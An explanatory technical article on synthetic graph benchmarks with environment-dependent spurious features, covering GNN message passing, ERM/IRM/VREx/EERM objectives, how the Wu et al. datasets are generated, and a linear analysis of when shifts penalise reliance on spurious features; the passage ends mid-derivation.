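# Synthetic node-classification benchmarks with environment-dependent spurious features

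## Node classification, environments and spurious features

A graph neural network (GNN) predicts something about a node in a network, such as the subject of a paper in a citation network, from the features of that node and its neighbours. A GNN can score well by using any pattern that holds in its training data, including patterns that will fail later or elsewhere. Researchers build synthetic benchmarks with environment-dependent spurious features to detect reliance on such patterns. They take a real graph, keep its original node features, and add features computed from the labels and from a number that represents the environment, meaning the conditions under which the data arose. Changing the number changes how the added features relate to the labels, so a model that relied on them in training should lose accuracy. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) published the first version in *Handling Distribution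 Shifts on Graphs*, together with a training method intended to do well on it.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. An adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges, with a 1 where two nodes are linked and a 0 elsewhere. The matrix $X$ holds one row of features per node, and $Y$ holds the labels. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, each row of $X$ typically records which words a paper contains, and the label is the paper's subject. Node classification is the task of predicting the missing labels from the graph, the features and the available labels, which can be few. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on 20 labelled papers per class.

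GNNs do this by message passing. In one step, every node collects its neighbours' current feature vectors, combines them with its own, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. After two steps a node's vector carries information from nodes two edges away. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling computes each step as

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad H^{(0)} = X,$$

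where $W^{(l)}$ holds the learned weights and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. The matrix $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with a link from every node to itself, because multiplying by $A$ alone would add up the neighbours and leave out the node in question.

The two factors of $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ normalise the adjacency matrix. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix that counts each node's links, including the one to itself. *Exploiting Contextual Information with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that without this normalisation, every multiplication changes the scale of the feature vectors, and a paper with a hundred citations would end up with much larger numbers than a paper with two. With normalisation, the message from node $j$ to node $i$ has weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the two nodes' link counts from $\tilde{D}$. If a node has three neighbours and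 each of those also has three, the node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors all get weight 1/4, so the step is a plain average.

Three other GNNs recur in this literature. GraphSAGE, from *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017), samples a fixed number of neighbours. In the form given in *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020), it applies one weight matrix to the node's own vector and another to the summary of its neighbours. GAT, the graph attention network, learns how much weight to give each neighbour, whereas a GCN calculates the weights from the link counts. GPRGNN learns how to balance information from node features against information from the graph's structure.

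### Environments, invariant features and spurious features

The terminology of environments comes from work on non-graph data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) assumes that training data come from separate environments, such as different places, times or measuring conditions. It calls a correlation spurious if we should not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Here $X_1$ denotes an invariant feature, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and $X_2$ denotes a spurious feature, whose relation to the label changes between environments.

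Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a citation network in which the task is to predict a paper's sub-area. The venue that published the paper is the invariant feature, since a computer-vision conference publishes mostly vision papers in any year. The citation index is the spurious feature because it depends on the environment as well as the sub-area. A high count might indicate one sub-area in data from 2010 and another in data from 2020. The mix of papers at real venues also changes over time, so one advantage of a synthetic dataset is that its builder decides which features are invariant.

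Training and test data can differ through covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, or through concept shift, in which the relation $P(Y \mid X)$ between input and label changes. For example, covariate shift occurs if vision conferences publish more papers one year, and concept shift occurs if a high citation count starts to indicate a different sub-area. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) points out that when only $P(X)$ changes, every predictor already counts as invariant, so a method that only promotes invariance should not improve on ordinary training. Planted spurious features produce concept shift because $P(Y \mid X_1, X_2)$ changes with the environment, while $P(Y \mid X_1)$ stays fixed. A new environment number will generally change the values of $X_2$ as well, so the benchmarks tend to contain both kinds of shift.

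### Why nodes are harder than images

Unlike photographs in a collection, which are roughly independent samples, nodes in a graph depend on one another. Two papers that cite each other share much of the input from which a GNN predicts their labels, so a graph of 2,700 papers provides less evidence than 2,700 independent samples would. Wu and colleagues handle this by breaking the graph into ego-graphs, each containing one node and everything within a fixed number of steps of it. They assume that a node's label depends only on its ego-graph and the environment, which lets them write the loss as a sum over nodes, although the ego-graphs still overlap. Message passing also lets the spurious features of a node's neighbours influence its prediction, in addition to the node's own.

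The shortage of training graphs is probably the bigger obstacle. Methods for finding invariance compare environments, so they need several. Node-level tasks usually have a single graph, with no record of which environment each node came from. Even when there are several graphs and each can stand for an environment, Wu and colleagues put the usual number of training graphs at fewer than five.

### Four training objectives

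The risk, or expected loss, of model $f$ in environment $e$ is $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$. The ideal model has the lowest worst-case risk over all environments, including unseen ones. We can't compute this worst-case risk from a few training environments, so the methods below minimise different quantities instead.

**Empirical risk minimisation (ERM)** is ordinary training. It pools the data and minimises the average loss,

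$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e} n_e\, R^e(f),$$

with $n_e$ the number of examples from environment $e$, $n$ their total, and each risk estimated from the data. A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how this goes wrong. Let $X_1$ be random with variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ equal $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $X_2$ equal $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The environment sets $\sigma^2$. Least squares on both features gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which at $\sigma^2 = 10$ come to about 0.09 and 0.91. Within that environment the rule is correct, because $X_2$ is a lightly blurred copy of the answer. In an environment with small $\sigma^2$ the same weights are badly off, and if something overwrites $X_2$ with arbitrary values the error has no upper limit. Predicting $Y$ as $X_1$ and ignoring $X_2$ is worse in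 training but remains valid throughout.

**Invariant risk minimisation (IRM)** searches for a representation $\Phi$ of the input such that one and the same classifier $w$ on top of it is optimal in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for all } e.$$

The constraint puts one optimisation problem inside another, which is expensive to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation, IRMv1:

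$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right].$$

Here $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient term measures whether rescaling the model's output would lower the loss in environment $e$. If the term is zero in every environment, the same multiplier suits them all. $\lambda$ controls the balance between predictive power and this form of invariance.

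**Variance risk extrapolation (VREx)** uses a simpler signal. A model that relies on a spurious feature will usually do better where the feature is strong than where it is weak, so VREx penalises unequal risks across the $m$ training environments:

$$\min_f \; \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\left(R^1(f), \ldots, R^m(f)\right) + \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f).$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is ERM. As $\beta$ grows, training pushes the losses in different environments closer together, even if this means a higher loss in the easier ones. Equal loss is the wrong target when some environments are noisier than others for reasons unrelated to spurious features. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that VREx performs poorly in this case and that IRM does better.

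IRM and VREx have helped little on graphs. *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) reports accuracy in new environments, averaged over four graph datasets. Under concept shift, ERM reached 59.57%, IRM 59.46% and VREx 59.83%. Under covariate shift, they reached 57.74%, 57.59% and 58.46%, respectively.

**Explore-to-Extrapolate Risk Minimization (EERM)**, the method of Wu and colleagues, carries the variance penalty over to the case of a single training graph $G$ by manufacturing the missing environments. It trains $K$ generators $g_{w_1}, \ldots, g_{w_K}$, each of which produces an altered copy of the graph, and a GNN with parameters $\theta$:

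$$\min_\theta \; \mathrm{Var}\left(\{L(g_{w_k^*}(G), Y; \theta)\}_{k=1}^{K}\right) + \frac{\beta}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} L(g_{w_k^*}(G), Y; \theta),$$

$$\text{where} \quad [w_1^*, \ldots, w_K^*] = \arg\max_{w_1, \ldots, w_K} \mathrm{Var}\left(\{L(g_{w_k}(G), Y; \theta)\}_{k=1}^{K}\right).$$

$L$ is the average loss over the nodes. The two parts pull against each other: the generators look for alterations that make the GNN's loss as uneven as possible, and the GNN learns to keep it even. (In this formula $\beta$ multiplies the mean and not the variance, so a large $\beta$ brings EERM closer to ERM, the reverse of its role in VREx.)

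EERM's generators add and delete edges, up to a limit, but leave node features and labels unchanged. Each node therefore keeps its own spurious feature value and label in every virtual environment, and only the neighbours it receives messages from differ. At test time, the synthetic benchmarks instead keep the edges and change $X_2$. Wu and colleagues offer theoretical reasons why the objective should still help, under assumptions about how the data are generated, but the changes EERM trains on do not directly match those the benchmarks make.

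### Colored MNIST

Researchers planted misleading features in images before they did so in graphs. For the 2019 IRM paper, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from MNIST's handwritten digits. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape alone can predict the label at most 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green so that colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training, but it agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the test environment.

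| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

ERM does far worse than guessing in the test environment, as expected of a model that classifies mainly by colour. The grayscale model is a useful reference because its input contains no colour. On graphs, the corresponding reference is X1-only accuracy, the accuracy of a model trained and tested without the spurious features.

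IRM did less well in later tests than in this table. DomainBed, a suite for comparing such methods, includes a standard procedure that chooses a method's settings from the training environments alone, as is necessary when the test environment is unknown. Under that procedure, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports 52.0% for ERM, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for VREx on the suite's Colored MNIST task, and the three methods stay within 1.5 points of one another on three further datasets. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the problem, making colour the invariant feature and the digit the changing one, and found failures of IRMv1 there. A method that scores well on one planted correlation may therefore not do well on another.

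### The source datasets

The graph benchmarks start from four public datasets. Kipf and Welling give the sizes of the three citation networks, and Wu and colleagues describe the fourth.

- Cora has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links, 1,433 word features and 7 subject classes.
- Citeseer has 3,327 papers, 4,732 links, 3,703 word features and 6 classes.
- Pubmed is the largest, with 19,717 papers and 44,338 links, but has only 500 word features and 3 classes.
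- Amazon-Photo is a network of 7,650 products, with 119,081 edges joining products that customers often buy together.

According to Wu and colleagues, the features of neighbouring nodes help with prediction in Cora but add almost nothing to the node's own features in Amazon-Photo. This difference affects how hard a planted feature is to ignore. Wu and colleagues also list 10 classes for Cora, while Kipf and Welling list 7, most likely because Wu and colleagues use a version of the dataset that replaces the real subject labels with generated ones.

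## How the synthetic datasets are built

Wu and colleagues kept the graph and original features of Cora or Amazon-Photo but replaced the real labels with the output of a random GNN, so they could be certain which features are invariant. They used another random GNN to produce the spurious features. A random GNN has randomly drawn, untrained weights, so it acts as an arbitrary but fixed rule for combining a node's inputs with those of its neighbours.

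### The 2022 recipe

The label generator takes the original features $X_1$ and the adjacency matrix $A$, and produces one output per class for each node. The class with the largest output becomes the node's label, encoded as a one-hot vector. The feature generator takes these vectors, each with the environment number appended, along with $A$, and outputs $X_2$. The model under test receives $X_1$ and $X_2$ concatenated.

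```
G_y = random GNN               # label generator, one output per class
G_x = random GNN               # feature generator

Y = one_hot(argmax(G_y(X1, A)))

for e in environments:         # ten environment numbers
    X2 = G_x([Y, e], A)
    graph[e] = (A, [X1, X2], Y)

train on one graph, validate on one, test on the other eight
```

The number of outputs of the label generator sets the number of classes, which is why Wu and colleagues list ten classes for Cora. They also list ten for Amazon-Photo, although the original dataset has eight according to *Enhancing Imbalanced Node Classification via Curriculum-Guided Feature Learning and Three-Stage Attention Network* (2026). The generated classes don't correspond to paper subjects or product types.

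The recipe adds no noise to the labels, so $X_1$ and the graph determine them completely. A model with the label generator's weights would classify every node correctly in every environment. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, the flipped labels limit any classifier that uses only shape to 75% accuracy. Wu and colleagues train a two-layer GCN on data from two-layer GCNs, so the trained model has roughly the right form to reproduce the labels, although a single graph may not contain enough information to find the weights.

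Because the labels in this version are noise-free, $X_1$ for a node and its neighbourhood determines the label, and $X_2$ adds no information in any environment. $P(Y \mid X_1, X_2)$ therefore stays the same across environments, unlike in the usual account of concept shift. Only the relation between the label and $X_2$ by itself changes.

The validation graph has its own environment number, different from the training graph's. Any choice based on validation accuracy, such as when to stop training, therefore favours models that cope with at least one change of environment. This makes the test somewhat easier than one where the experimenter has data only from the training environment.

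### Dimensions, noise and scale

The written recipe doesn't give the number of spurious features, the sizes of the generators' layers, the noise level or the class sizes. The paper's code repository, *GraphOOD-EERM*, has a separate script for constructing the data and an option for choosing the type of generator. More detail is available in the code for CaNet, the training method from *Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2024). Its training pipeline is based on the 2022 code. Its data generator produces the original-label version, which keeps the real labels, but a disabled line still defines a random GCN that would map $X_1$ to classes, probably a remnant of the 2022 recipe. The later code is therefore a reasonable guide to how such a generator works, though its exact settings may differ from those of 2022.

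In the *CaNet* code, the feature generator is a two-layer GCN with ten hidden units, ten outputs, and a ReLU between the layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each Cora node therefore has ten spurious features in addition to its 1,433 original ones. The code adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every spurious value. It does not balance class sizes.

The two sets of features have very different scales. The code divides each row of $X_1$ by its sum, so a paper that contains 20 of the dictionary words has 20 entries of 0.05 and zeros elsewhere. It does not rescale $X_2$. With PyTorch's default initial weights, switching environments should change each spurious feature by an amount with a standard deviation of about 0.33, more than three times the noise. Gradient descent generally responds faster to inputs with larger values, so this scaling probably makes the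 spurious features easier to learn than their small number would suggest.

The code also handles the environment differently from the written 2022 recipe. It doesn't pass the environment through the GCN along with the labels. Instead, a separate linear layer converts the environment into a vector $b_e$ of ten numbers, and the code adds this vector to the features of every node:

$$X_2^{(e)} = G_x(Y, A) + \mathbf{1}\,b_e^{\top} + \text{noise}.$$

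Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so every node gets the same $b_e$. The term that depends on the labels, $G_x(Y, A)$, is identical in all environments.

### A three-node example

For example, suppose three nodes in a line are labelled A, A and B, and each node averages the one-hot labels of itself and its neighbours. Node 1 averages two A labels and gets (1, 0). Node 2 averages A, A and B and gets (2/3, 1/3). Node 3 averages A and B and gets (1/2, 1/2). The environment then adds $e \times (0.5, -0.5)$ to each result.

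| Node | Label | Averaged labels | $X_2$ at $e=1$ | $X_2$ at $e=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0) | (1.50, −0.50) | (5.50, −4.50) |
| 2 | A | (2/3, 1/3) | (1.17, −0.17) | (5.17, −4.17) |
| 3 | B | (1/2, 1/2) | (1.00, 0.00) | (5.00, −4.00) |

Suppose a model trained at $e=1$ has learned to predict A whenever the first coordinate exceeds 1.1. It classifies all three nodes correctly. At $e=9$ every first coordinate is far above 1.1, so the model predicts A for all three and gets node 3 wrong.

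The model fails even though the A nodes still have higher first coordinates than the B node, by the same margins as before. The environment has shifted all the values of $X_2$ by the same amount. A threshold of 5.1 would work perfectly at $e=9$. So would a rule that subtracts the graph average (1.22 at $e=1$ and 5.22 at $e=9$) and then compares the remainder with a single threshold.

Colored MNIST changes the data more severely than translation does, because the colour that indicated one class in training indicates the other in the test. Subtracting an average can't undo this reversal of the correlation. In the three-node graph, a reversal would give the B node the highest first coordinate. A model that stays accurate under translation may only have learned to compare nodes with one another, which would not help it under a reversal.

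Translation also leaves some of the information in $X_2$ unchanged. If the example had a third class, C, and a third coordinate, and the environment still shifted only the first two coordinates, the third would indicate C equally well in every environment. A model could rely on it without losing accuracy, even though the benchmark's builder counts it as spurious.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in the *CaNet* code, which creates six environments, each with its own vector $b_e$. The differences between these six vectors span at most five directions. $X_2$ has ten dimensions, so there are at least five other directions in which the nodes don't shift between environments. The label signal will almost always extend into those directions, because the generator's random weights spread it across all ten features. A model can therefore keep using $X_2$ and still have stable accuracy on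 such data.

*Rethinking Graph Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) describes a variant with the same additive structure. It makes five copies of each graph and keeps the real labels. A random GNN converts the labels into one set of features, and a random network without message passing converts Gaussian noise, centred on the environment number, into another. The method adds the two sets and appends the sum to the original features. The paper calls the features derived from the labels invariant, and they do have the same relation to the labels in all five graphs. The noise hides this relation to a varying degree but cannot reverse it, because the noise is unrelated to the labels.

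### What nonlinearity and node degree change

In the 2022 recipe as written, the feature generator takes the environment number as input along with the labels. If the generator is linear and averages over neighbours, the result is still a pure translation. This is nearly the case for SGC, one of the generators Wu and colleagues tried, which is a simplified GCN without nonlinear functions between its layers. Their standard generator is an ordinary GCN, whose ReLU allows more complicated changes.

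A hidden unit with ReLU outputs zero whenever the sum of its inputs is negative. The environment number can push that sum below zero for every node, and the unit then transmits nothing about the labels. To see how this could reverse a correlation, let $s$ be the first coordinate of the averaged labels in the three-node graph (1, 2/3 and 1/2), and let a spurious feature be the difference between two hidden units:

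$$x = \max(0,\; 2s - 0.5e) \;-\; \max(0,\; s + 0.5e).$$

At $e=1$ both units are active, and the three nodes get 0, −0.33 and −0.50, so the A nodes have the higher values. At $e=9$ the first term is zero for all three nodes, and subtracting the second term gives −5.50, −5.17 and −5.00. The B node now has the highest value.

Whether a reversal like this occurs depends on the random weights. It requires some units to switch on or off between the training and test environments. When the environment number is large enough to outweigh the labels at a unit, that unit is either on for every node or off for every node, and any further increase only shifts its output by the same amount for all nodes. If the builder feeds in the raw environment number, the higher-numbered environments may therefore differ mostly by a constant shift.

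The weights $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ that the GCN uses to combine neighbours do not generally sum to 1, so a constant input produces different outputs at different nodes. In the three-node graph, the weights sum to about 0.91 at the end nodes and 1.15 at the middle node, so at $e=9$ the environment adds 4.09 to the first coordinate at the ends and 5.17 in the middle. Node 1's first coordinate is slightly higher than node 2's at $e=1$ (1.36 against 1.32) but lower at $e=9$ (5.00 against 5.92). This change in order is harmless here because both nodes belong to class A, but in a larger graph the same effect can change the order of nodes from different classes.

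These effects are stronger when a GNN sums neighbours' vectors without normalising. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in the code notes for *Empowering Graph Neural Networks with Test-Time Graph Transformation* that the GCN in the EERM experiments does not normalise the adjacency matrix, and they restored the normalisation when they reused the data. Without it, a trained GCN with self-loops multiplies a shift in $X_2$ by 3 at a node with two neighbours and by 101 at a node with a hundred. This amplification may cause part of the model's accuracy loss in a new environment, and a normalised GCN trained on the same files could lose less.

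### The same nodes in training and testing

The ten graphs differ only in $X_2$. The label generator receives the same $X_1$ and edges each time, and its weights are fixed, so it produces the same labels. Redrawing the weights for each environment would change the relation between $X_1$ and the label, so $X_1$ would no longer be the invariant feature that Wu and colleagues describe. The *CaNet* code explicitly copies the original edges, features and labels into each environment and computes only new spurious features.

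A model trained on one of these graphs has therefore already seen the correct label of every node in the eight test graphs. A lookup table that stores each node's row of $X_1$ with its label would score 100% on all eight, as long as no two nodes with different labels have identical rows. But the table would not capture how $X_1$ and the neighbourhood determine the label, so it would be useless for classifying a new paper.

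OOD accuracy on this benchmark measures only whether a model still classifies familiar nodes correctly when some of their features change. A large drop in accuracy between environments is good evidence that the model was relying on $X_2$, since nothing else has changed. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the general rule that links $X_1$ to the labels, memorised the nodes by their $X_1$, or used a part of $X_2$ that the environment does not affect.

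The eight test graphs also share the same nodes, labels and edges, so each adds less evidence than a separate graph would. If a finding holds across all eight, it does not depend on a particular environment number, but it could still depend on the graph or on the generators' particular weights.

A builder can reduce the overlap by withholding some nodes' labels in training and reporting test accuracy separately for those nodes. This separates memorised labels from learned ones, but it doesn't test the model on new edges, because those nodes stay in the same graph and pass messages to the others.

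### Checks before using a generated dataset

A random GNN can easily produce classes of very unequal size. ReLU makes all hidden values zero or positive, so the hidden vectors of different nodes point in broadly similar directions, and the same output is often the largest at many nodes. Averaging over neighbours makes the nodes even more alike, so some of the ten classes could be almost empty. If one class contained 60% of the nodes, a model that always predicted it would score 60% in every environment. The model would look perfectly stable without using any features, so a builder should report the size of the largest class next to the accuracies.

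Maekawa, Noda and colleagues, in *Beyond Real-world Benchmark Datasets* (2022), compare GNNs on artificial graphs whose characteristics the experimenter controls, including class sizes and graph structure. Experimenters can then measure, for example, how a GNN's accuracy depends on class imbalance while holding other characteristics fixed. Wu and colleagues instead take the graph structure from a real dataset, let random weights determine the class sizes, and vary only the spurious features. The two approaches could be combined by adding environment-dependent features to a graph from a controlled generator, which would also allow nodes and edges to change between environments.

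The next measurement is X1-only accuracy, the reference level for a model that ignores the spurious features. When the labels contain no noise, any shortfall from 100% reflects the difficulty of learning the rule, because the inputs contain all the information needed to predict the labels. Measuring X1-only accuracy on withheld nodes is also useful, because if it is near 100% on nodes seen in training and much lower on withheld ones, the reference model is mostly memorising.

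A builder can check how the relation between $X_2$ and the label changes across environments by training a model only on $X_2$. Training and testing it within each environment first shows whether $X_2$ predicts the labels there. The builder can then train it in one environment and test it in the others, and repeat that test after subtracting each graph's average from its spurious features. In the three-node example, accuracy is 100% within each environment, falls to 67% when the model is trained at $e=1$ and tested at $e=9$, and returns to 100% after the subtraction. This pattern indicates translation. If accuracy stays low after the subtraction, the relation has changed in some other way, and the builder can check whether the sign of the correlation differs between environments.

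A network without message passing is also a useful baseline on the same inputs. *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (2025) uses this comparison on synthetic graphs for a different task, classifying whole graphs. In one condition, it also shuffles the node features independently of the graph structure to test whether the models use the structure or only correlations between features and labels. GNNs consistently outperformed the simpler network only when the node features were unreliable or uninformative. With planted features, the generator has already averaged the labels over each node's neighbourhood, so a network that ignores edges may be able to predict the label from $X_2$. High training accuracy would then be weak evidence that a GNN is using message passing.

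Finally, a builder should generate the dataset several times with different random weights. Almost everything discussed above varies from draw to draw, including the class sizes, the strength of the label signal in $X_2$ and the presence of reversals. The *CaNet* code instead saves the first dataset it generates and loads that file from then on. The file's name records the numbers of classes, spurious features and environments but not the random seed, so a user who changes the seed still gets the old data unless they delete the file. The default five runs each restart the model on that one dataset, so the spread of the results measures differences in training but not how much the accuracies would change with another pair of generators.

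## What theory predicts about reliance on spurious features

Wu and colleagues analyse a linear version of their benchmark, in which every node has one invariant and one spurious feature and the label is a number instead of a class. The model is simple enough for them to calculate exactly how much weight ordinary training puts on the spurious feature. They also calculate that the environment has to shift quite far before that weight does any harm.

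### A linear model of the planted feature

Let $N_v$ contain node $v$ and its neighbours. The label and the spurious feature are

$$y_v = \frac{1}{|N_v|}\sum_{u \in N_v} x^1_u + n^1_v, \qquad x^2_v = \frac{1}{|N_v|}\sum_{u \in N_v} y_u + n^2_v + \epsilon.$$

The noise terms $n^1_v$ and $n^2_v$ are independent and have variance 1. The environment effect $\epsilon$ has mean zero and variance $s$ across environments. Here it is a single number that the environment adds to every node's spurious feature, so a new environment translates $x^2$, as in the three-node example. A one-layer GCN predicts

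$$\hat{y}_v = \frac{1}{|N_v|}\sum_{u \in N_v} \left(\theta_1 x^1_u + \theta_2 x^2_u\right),$$

and the ideal weights are $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$.

To find the weights that ERM chooses, write $a_v$ for the average of $x^1$ over $N_v$, so that $y_v = a_v + n^1_v$. The proof treats the averaged spurious feature as the node's own label plus noise, $a_v + n^1_v + n^2_v + \epsilon$. The prediction error is then

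$$\hat{y}_v - y_v = (\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)\,a_v - (1 - \theta_2)\,n^1_v + \theta_2 n^2_v + \theta_2 \epsilon.$$

Squaring this and averaging over nodes, noise and environments gives the expected risk, with $A$ for the average of $a_v^2$:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = (\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)^2 A + (1-\theta_2)^2 + \theta_2^2(1+s).$$

The first term disappears when $\theta_1 = 1 - \theta_2$. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives $\theta_2(2+s) = 1$, so

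$$\theta_1 = \frac{1+s}{2+s}, \qquad \theta_2 = \frac{1}{2+s}.$$

The spurious weight shrinks as environments become more variable, from 1/3 at $s = 1$ to 0.1 at $s = 8$, but it never reaches zero. The other weight grows from 2/3 to 0.9.

ERM uses the spurious feature $x^2$ because it contains a copy of the label noise $n^1_v$, which the invariant feature cannot predict. If the label noise has variance $\nu$ instead of 1, the same calculation gives $\theta_2 = \nu/(\nu + 1 + s)$, which is zero when the labels have no noise.

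Wu and colleagues describe their synthetic datasets as a generalised version of this linear model, but the random GNN generates labels without noise. The linear theory therefore predicts that a model won't rely on $X_2$ in the synthetic-label version if it can represent the labelling rule and has enough data to learn it. Any reliance in that version must have a cause other than label noise, such as too little data or a spurious feature that gradient descent learns faster. The original-label version is closer to the linear model because word counts and citations don't fully determine a paper's subject.

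The proof also departs from the model's definition. The spurious feature is already an average of neighbours' labels, and the GCN averages it again, but the proof omits this second averaging. It is therefore exact only on a graph without edges, where each node's neighbourhood contains just the node itself. With the averaging restored, $x^2$ carries a weaker copy of the node's own label noise. If every node has three neighbours, the graph has no short loops, and nearby nodes share the same $a_v$, the ERM weight on the spurious feature at $s = 1$ is about 0.18 instead of 0.33. ERM still relies on the spurious feature, but the formula $1/(2+s)$ does not accurately predict its weight on real graphs.

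### When a shift penalises reliance

Wu and colleagues stop at the weights. Their expression for the error also gives the risk in each environment, which they don't work out. For any model with $\theta_1 = 1 - \theta_2$ it is

$$R(\epsilon) = (1-\theta_2)^2 + \theta_2^2 + \theta_2^2\epsilon^2.$$

The invariant predictor has risk 1 everywhere, because it cannot predict the label noise. At $s = 1$, ERM has risk $5/9 + \epsilon^2/9$.

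| Environment effect $\epsilon$ | ERM risk | Invariant predictor's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 1 |

ERM is the better predictor until $|\epsilon|$ exceeds 2 or, for general $s$, until $\epsilon^2$ exceeds $2(1+s)$. If $\epsilon$ is Gaussian with variance 1, only about 5% of environments lie beyond the threshold. Even for very large $s$, ERM is better in at least 84% of environments drawn from the same distribution as the training environments.

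For a known $\epsilon$, the best predictor in this model gives the spurious feature a weight of $1/(2+\epsilon^2)$, which is always positive, so the invariant predictor is not optimal in any single environment. It is better in the worst case, because its risk stays at 1 however large $\epsilon$ becomes, while the risk of any model with a fixed nonzero spurious weight grows without limit.

The benchmark has only one training graph, which changes the threshold. Within that graph $\epsilon$ is constant, so a model with an intercept can subtract its effect. ERM then gives both features a weight of 1/2. Its risk in a new environment $\epsilon'$ is $1/2 + (\epsilon' - \epsilon)^2/4$, which exceeds the invariant predictor's risk only when the two environments differ by more than $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. This threshold is still larger than the standard deviation of the noise in either feature.

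In a test environment below the threshold, a model scores better by relying on the spurious features, which is the behaviour the benchmark is supposed to detect. A benchmark made of such environments is misspecified because the invariant model does not get the best test score. One can check for this by comparing ERM's OOD accuracy with X1-only accuracy. If ERM's is higher, the spurious features still help on balance, and the shift is too mild to favour a model that ignores them. The exact threshold for accuracy will differ from the one for squared error, since a translation affects a classifier's accuracy only when it moves nodes across a decision boundary.

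Colored MNIST passes this check because its test environment reverses the correlation. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), the baseline methods do poorly in the reversed environment (−90%). The gap between the worst and the median accuracy remains large after adding another training environment in which colour is positively related to the label, but narrows considerably if the relation in the added environment is negative (−80%). The −90% environment is therefore a severe test only for models that have not seen a similar reversal in training.

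Mild shifts could also explain some of ERM's good results elsewhere. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, reports state-of-the-art performance from carefully implemented ERM on all seven datasets tested. This could mean that the invariance methods don't find invariant features, or that relying on such features doesn't improve performance in the test environments. The ranking of methods alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

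Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among its trained models. The linear model supports this. Suppose an experimenter has both the ERM model for $s = 1$ and the invariant model, and picks whichever does better on a single validation environment. If that environment has $|\epsilon| < 2$, the experimenter picks the ERM model, even if every test environment has $|\epsilon|$ far above 2.

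### Does equal risk imply invariance?

According to Wu and colleagues' second proposition, which motivates the variance penalty in EERM, the variance of the risk across environments is minimal if and only if the weights are (1, 0). The "only if" part is false. When $\theta_2 = 0$, the risk is $(\theta_1 - 1)^2 A + 1$, which doesn't contain $\epsilon$. The variance is therefore zero for every value of $\theta_1$, including $\theta_1 = 0$, where the model predicts zero for every node. The error in the proof occurs in differentiating the squared risk, where an average of fourth powers is used instead of the square of an average.

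The claim would be more plausible if the invariant feature varied in size between environments, but all ten graphs in the synthetic datasets share the same $X_1$. If its size did vary, $A$ would vary too, and among models with $\theta_2 = 0$ only $\theta_1 = 1$ would keep the risk constant.

A model can also rely on the spurious feature and still have the same risk in both environments. Suppose $\epsilon$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, which gives it mean zero and variance 1, as the proposition requires. When $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$, the risk depends on $\epsilon$ only through $\epsilon^2$, so it is the same in both environments. ERM's weights of 2/3 and 1/3 sum to 1, so they give zero variance of risk across environments. They also satisfy the IRMv1 condition in both environments if $a_v$ averages to zero.

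This can happen with any two environments, not only those with symmetric values. A model with an intercept can place its errors symmetrically around the midpoint between the two effects, which equalises the risks whatever its spurious weight. Three environments with different values of $\epsilon$ are enough to prevent this, because the risk is a quadratic function of $\epsilon$ and cannot take the same value at three points unless $\theta_2 = 0$.

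Variance alone cannot set $\theta_1$, so EERM adds the mean risk, multiplied by $\beta$. This brings back some of ERM's incentive. For Gaussian $\epsilon$, the variance of $\epsilon^2$ is $2s^2$, and the objective with $\theta_1 = 1 - \theta_2$ becomes

$$2s^2\theta_2^4 + \beta\left[1 - 2\theta_2 + (2+s)\theta_2^2\right].$$

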